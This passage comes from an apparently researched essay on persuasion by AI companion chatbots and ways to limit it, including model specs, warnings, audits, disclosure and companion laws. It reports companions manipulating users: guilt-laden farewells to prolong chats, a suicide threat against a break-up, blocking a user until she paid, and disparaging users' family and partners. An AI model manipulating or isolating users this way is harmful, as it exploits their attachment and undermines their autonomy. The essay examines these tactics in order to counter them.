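Using guilt to keep people talking evidently doesn't require a bond. A ban on this tactic would be easy to justify, since it doesn't give people more pleasure, but it would do little about persuasion that depends on a bond. De Freitas and colleagues leave open the possibility that guilt works better on someone who has talked to a companion for a year.

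In another experiment, they had 1,137 people read an exchange with a fictional companion. Needy or coercive farewells made readers more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" message did neither, although it had kept people in the conversation most effectively. Customers' annoyance may therefore deter companies from clumsy manipulation but not from the most effective kind.

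Companions can behave much more harshly in long relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one companion threatened to kill itself when its user tried to end the relationship. "That scared me a lot," the user said. Another companion would block its user after an argument. She used up her free daily messages trying to win it back and then had to pay for more. The researchers recruited some participants because they had posted publicly about their relationships, so these cases don't show how often companions behave this way.

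The paper recommends that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the level of intimacy the user shows, and stop ending almost every reply with another question. These changes would take very little away from most users, but they could cost companies money because many companion apps earn more when people talk for longer.

### Rules about persuasion

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version of its document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One of the document's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

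Under OpenAI's updated *Model Spec*, models should mention things a user may have overlooked but leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". He also reports that OpenAI's red lines have not changed. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, these included OpenAI's promise not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy".

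The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. It also asks Claude to help people who rely on it for emotional support find other sources of support.

Rules against emotional appeals would stop a companion from telling Ruth, "After all we've been through, surely you can trust me about the router." But Len made no such appeal. He talked about routers, and Ruth gave his words more weight because she liked him. A chatbot could follow every such rule and still have more influence over an attached user than over a new one.

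A stricter rule would keep companions from taking sides on disputed questions. A companion could not argue for or against a universal basic income, whether or not the user was attached to the companion. But someone would have to decide which questions count as disputed. If vaccine safety counted, an attached user who asked about it would get no help from the source she trusts most.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that users can override only with an explicit instruction, so that the change stays visible. Over a year-long relationship, though, a user may forget her early instructions. If she once told her companion to share her distrust of gadgets, she might later mistake its agreement for independent support. The companion could easily remind her of her instructions from time to time.

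These documents also set targets that models don't always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour.

### Warnings and lessons

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them makes it much less persuasive, at least when they haven't talked to it before. Orchinik and Rand tested such a warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their political views. Some discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and others one of 15 issues with Grok 4.5. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

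Without the warning, opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100. The warning cut this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the Grok experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue, but this made no further detectable difference. The warnings did not clearly lower people's trust in AI overall.

A warning might achieve more than weakening the bond. Suppose an argument moves opinion by 10 points when it comes from a new chatbot and by 12 when it comes from a companion. The bond adds 2 points, so weakening it could reduce the effect by at most that much.

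| Measure | Shift when the companion argues |
|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Remove the bond completely | 10 points |
| A warning that halves all persuasion | 6 points |
| A warning that halves the argument's effect but not the bond's | 7 points |
| A warning that attached users ignore | 12 points |

The last row describes a real possibility. Nobody in these experiments had a history with the chatbot, and an attached user might accept that AI models can manipulate people but make an exception for her own. Participants also saw the warning only once, just before they needed it, while someone who saw it every morning for a year would probably stop reading it.

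Warnings can also make false beliefs harder to correct. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. Showing a warning only when a chatbot had instructions to persuade would avoid much of this problem, but it would depend on the operator being honest about those instructions.

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong ones, and reading the text did not help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found that AI literacy teaching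 improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

Neither study involved a bond or an attempt to persuade. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better than the text because it described a motive that people could be suspicious of, whereas the text explained that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and students had to find those themselves.

### Keeping other people involved

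Two sceptical friends could make Ruth much less sure of the router theory, but only if she told them about it. A chatbot could suggest that she discuss the theory with her sister, or at least not give her reasons to avoid her sister.

Developers have begun to train models to point users towards other people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, that trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. These results describe the model's replies, so they don't show whether users contacted anyone or whether doing so changed what they believed. OpenAI also added principles for teenagers, which direct those in imminent danger to emergency services or a crisis line,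 but this is a safety measure and doesn't address belief.

How a companion words its encouragement to see other people may determine whether it helps. When one woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed it might be good for her but added, "until then, you always have me". She had already begun to see the companion as more like a person after an earlier reassurance of this kind. A benchmark might score the later reply as encouraging human contact, although it also invited her to stay with the companion.

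Other companions openly competed with the people in their users' lives. One told its user that her parents might not understand what a concert meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand. Another messaged its user "I could be better" while she was visiting her boyfriend. A rule against disparaging a user's friends and family would be easier to enforce than a duty to promote friendship, because a tester can recognise an insult more easily than a half-hearted suggestion to see friends.

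*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomised trial in which relationships with AI companions drew time and energy away from human relationships for some groups of people. If a companion takes up the evenings Ruth used to spend with her sister, an occasional prompt to call her sister may not make up for it.

Prompts to consult friends or family could also hurt users. P3, who credited an AI companion with helping them leave a religion, might have faced hostility at home if the companion had insisted on involving the family. Someone with no friends may find the suggestion painful, and friends who share the false belief wouldn't correct it. A companion could instead offer to put the question to a second chatbot that has no record of the relationship. The second chatbot might repeat the first one's mistakes, but it would have no reason to protect the user's feelings and no history of agreeing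 with her.

### Restraining the operator

A company that controls millions of companions could change what they argue for without telling anyone. One way to do this is through system messages (hidden instructions to the model), which OpenAI has committed never to use to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment would rule out the method that Velez and colleagues used to make an assistant argue about universal basic income. OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

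The promise about system messages covers only OpenAI's own products. The 2025 Spec encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require them to, as long as they complied with OpenAI's usage policies. Another company's companion app could therefore give an OpenAI model instructions that ChatGPT would not have. OpenAI argued that developers who restrict their users too much will lose customers, but customers who are attached to a product are less likely to leave it.

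Outside audits can check whether a company keeps its promises. OpenAI has published its own tests, which use a small number of scenarios to cover as much of the Spec as possible, but outsiders may reach harsher conclusions. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's product for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas.

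Auditing a companion for political influence would be harder, because the auditor would need to test it with long, affectionate chat histories and notice small changes in emphasis. Access to real users' conversations would help, but those are among the most private records a company holds.

Disclosure is a cheaper measure. A law could require a companion to tell users beforehand when a sponsor or political group has paid for or requested a recommendation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the intent to persuade made a chatbot clearly less persuasive. Honest operators would lose little except the extra influence they had bought. Dishonest operators would ignore the rule, so disclosure also needs audits.

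### When a companion changes hands

Control over a companion can pass to a company its users never chose, as the sale of Character.AI's platform shows. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, it said a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service would keep running, and the buyer would get users' data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Attorneys general from 42 states had objected to a sale of users' chats.

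The dispute was about privacy, but a transfer like this could also affect what users believe. A buyer that holds the chat records knows what each user fears, whom she has quarrelled with and which arguments have worked on her before. It can keep the companion's name and manner while changing the model or its instructions. Ruth came to trust the old version over a winter of conversations, and she might trust the new one without realising that anything has changed. There is no sign that Character.AI's buyer plans to do this.

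Courts or lawmakers could require the buyer of a companion app to get each user's consent before receiving their chats. They could also require the buyer to announce any change that affects what the companions recommend, or to let users take their records elsewhere. Under a consent rule, users who missed the email asking for consent would lose a companion they were attached to, and people have grieved over much smaller changes. A sensible default might be to keep the old records locked until the user next logs in and decides.

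### What the laws cover

Laws on companion AI mostly deal with suicide, children and disclosure that the companion is not human. The table describes two American laws as they stood when they took effect, one provision of the EU's AI Act, and the draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Law | Main requirements | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the companion is AI if users could be misled; have a plan to prevent content that encourages self-harm; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; protect them from sexual material | Disclosure, self-harm and minors |
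| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human | Disclosure and self-harm |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025 | Avoid manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | Belief, but only if it leads to harmful behaviour |
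| China's draft rules on human-like AI services | Avoid "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions; do not aim to replace human contact; let users leave easily; remind them to pause after two hours | Dependence, isolation and some influence on decisions |

The two American laws would do little about relational persuasion, because people who know that their companion is software can still love it and be persuaded by it. The three-hour reminders also come late. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a few hours of conversation spread over a month changed what people believed about AI consciousness.

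Article 5 of the EU AI Act goes further, because it covers techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. But a regulator would have to show that the technique changed someone's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion that manipulated a user into stopping her medication might meet that test. One that persuaded her to unplug her router would not. One that shifted a million users' views on a tax by two points each probably would not either, since no single user would be harmed much.

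China's draft came closest to addressing the mechanisms in this literature, because it would have covered emotional pressure, the replacement of human contact and obstacles to leaving. But the phrase "unreasonable decisions" gives officials wide discretion over what counts as unreasonable. A government that wanted to control what people believe could use such a rule against AI companions whose output contradicts its views.

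### The case against strict limits

Many people get comfort from these bonds. De Freitas and colleagues criticize how companions say goodbye, but they also cite their own earlier finding that companions ease loneliness by making people feel heard. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness. These results could both be right if talking to a chatbot helps lonely people but extra warmth adds nothing. In that case, the average user would lose little from modest limits on warmth, but some people might lose more, such as the man who valued his companion's shared experience of autism.

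Adults also choose many other relationships that shape their beliefs. Ruth may befriend Len, join a church or listen to the same radio host every morning, and no law limits how likeable any of them may be. OpenAI's Spec raises a similar worry about models that substitute their own judgement for the user's, "risking paternalism or worse". This is a strong argument against forbidding people to have companions they love, but a much weaker one against rules for operators. An operator may have a hidden sponsor that Ruth did not choose, and it could change the opinions of a million users in one week, which a friend like Len could not do.

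Bonds might also help people accept accurate information. A man who distrusts doctors and journalists may listen to a companion chatbot he has talked to for a year, and he benefits if it tells him the truth about a vaccine. A bond is not essential for this, since chatbots can already weaken conspiracy beliefs among people who have no bond with them. But some people would never agree to such a conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Any measure that reduces a bond's influence in general would also reduce this benefit, whereas measures against false claims, sycophancy and hidden aims would leave most of it intact.

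The hardest problem is telling manipulation from ordinary influence. In the brainwashing dispute, many parents who disliked their children's new beliefs assumed that only a sinister technique could explain them. To avoid the same mistake, a usable rule must be based on the method of influence, regardless of what anyone thinks of the resulting belief.

One possible test is whether the influence would continue if the user learned how it worked. If Ruth found out that her chatbot kept mentioning routers because the subject kept her talking, she would probably discount what it had told her. She would have no reason to do so if she learned that it had mentioned a sleep study because she asked about sleep. The test works well for hidden sponsors and invented feelings, but less well for attachment itself, because a devoted user might learn exactly why her companion had misled her, forgive it, and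 go on believing what it said.
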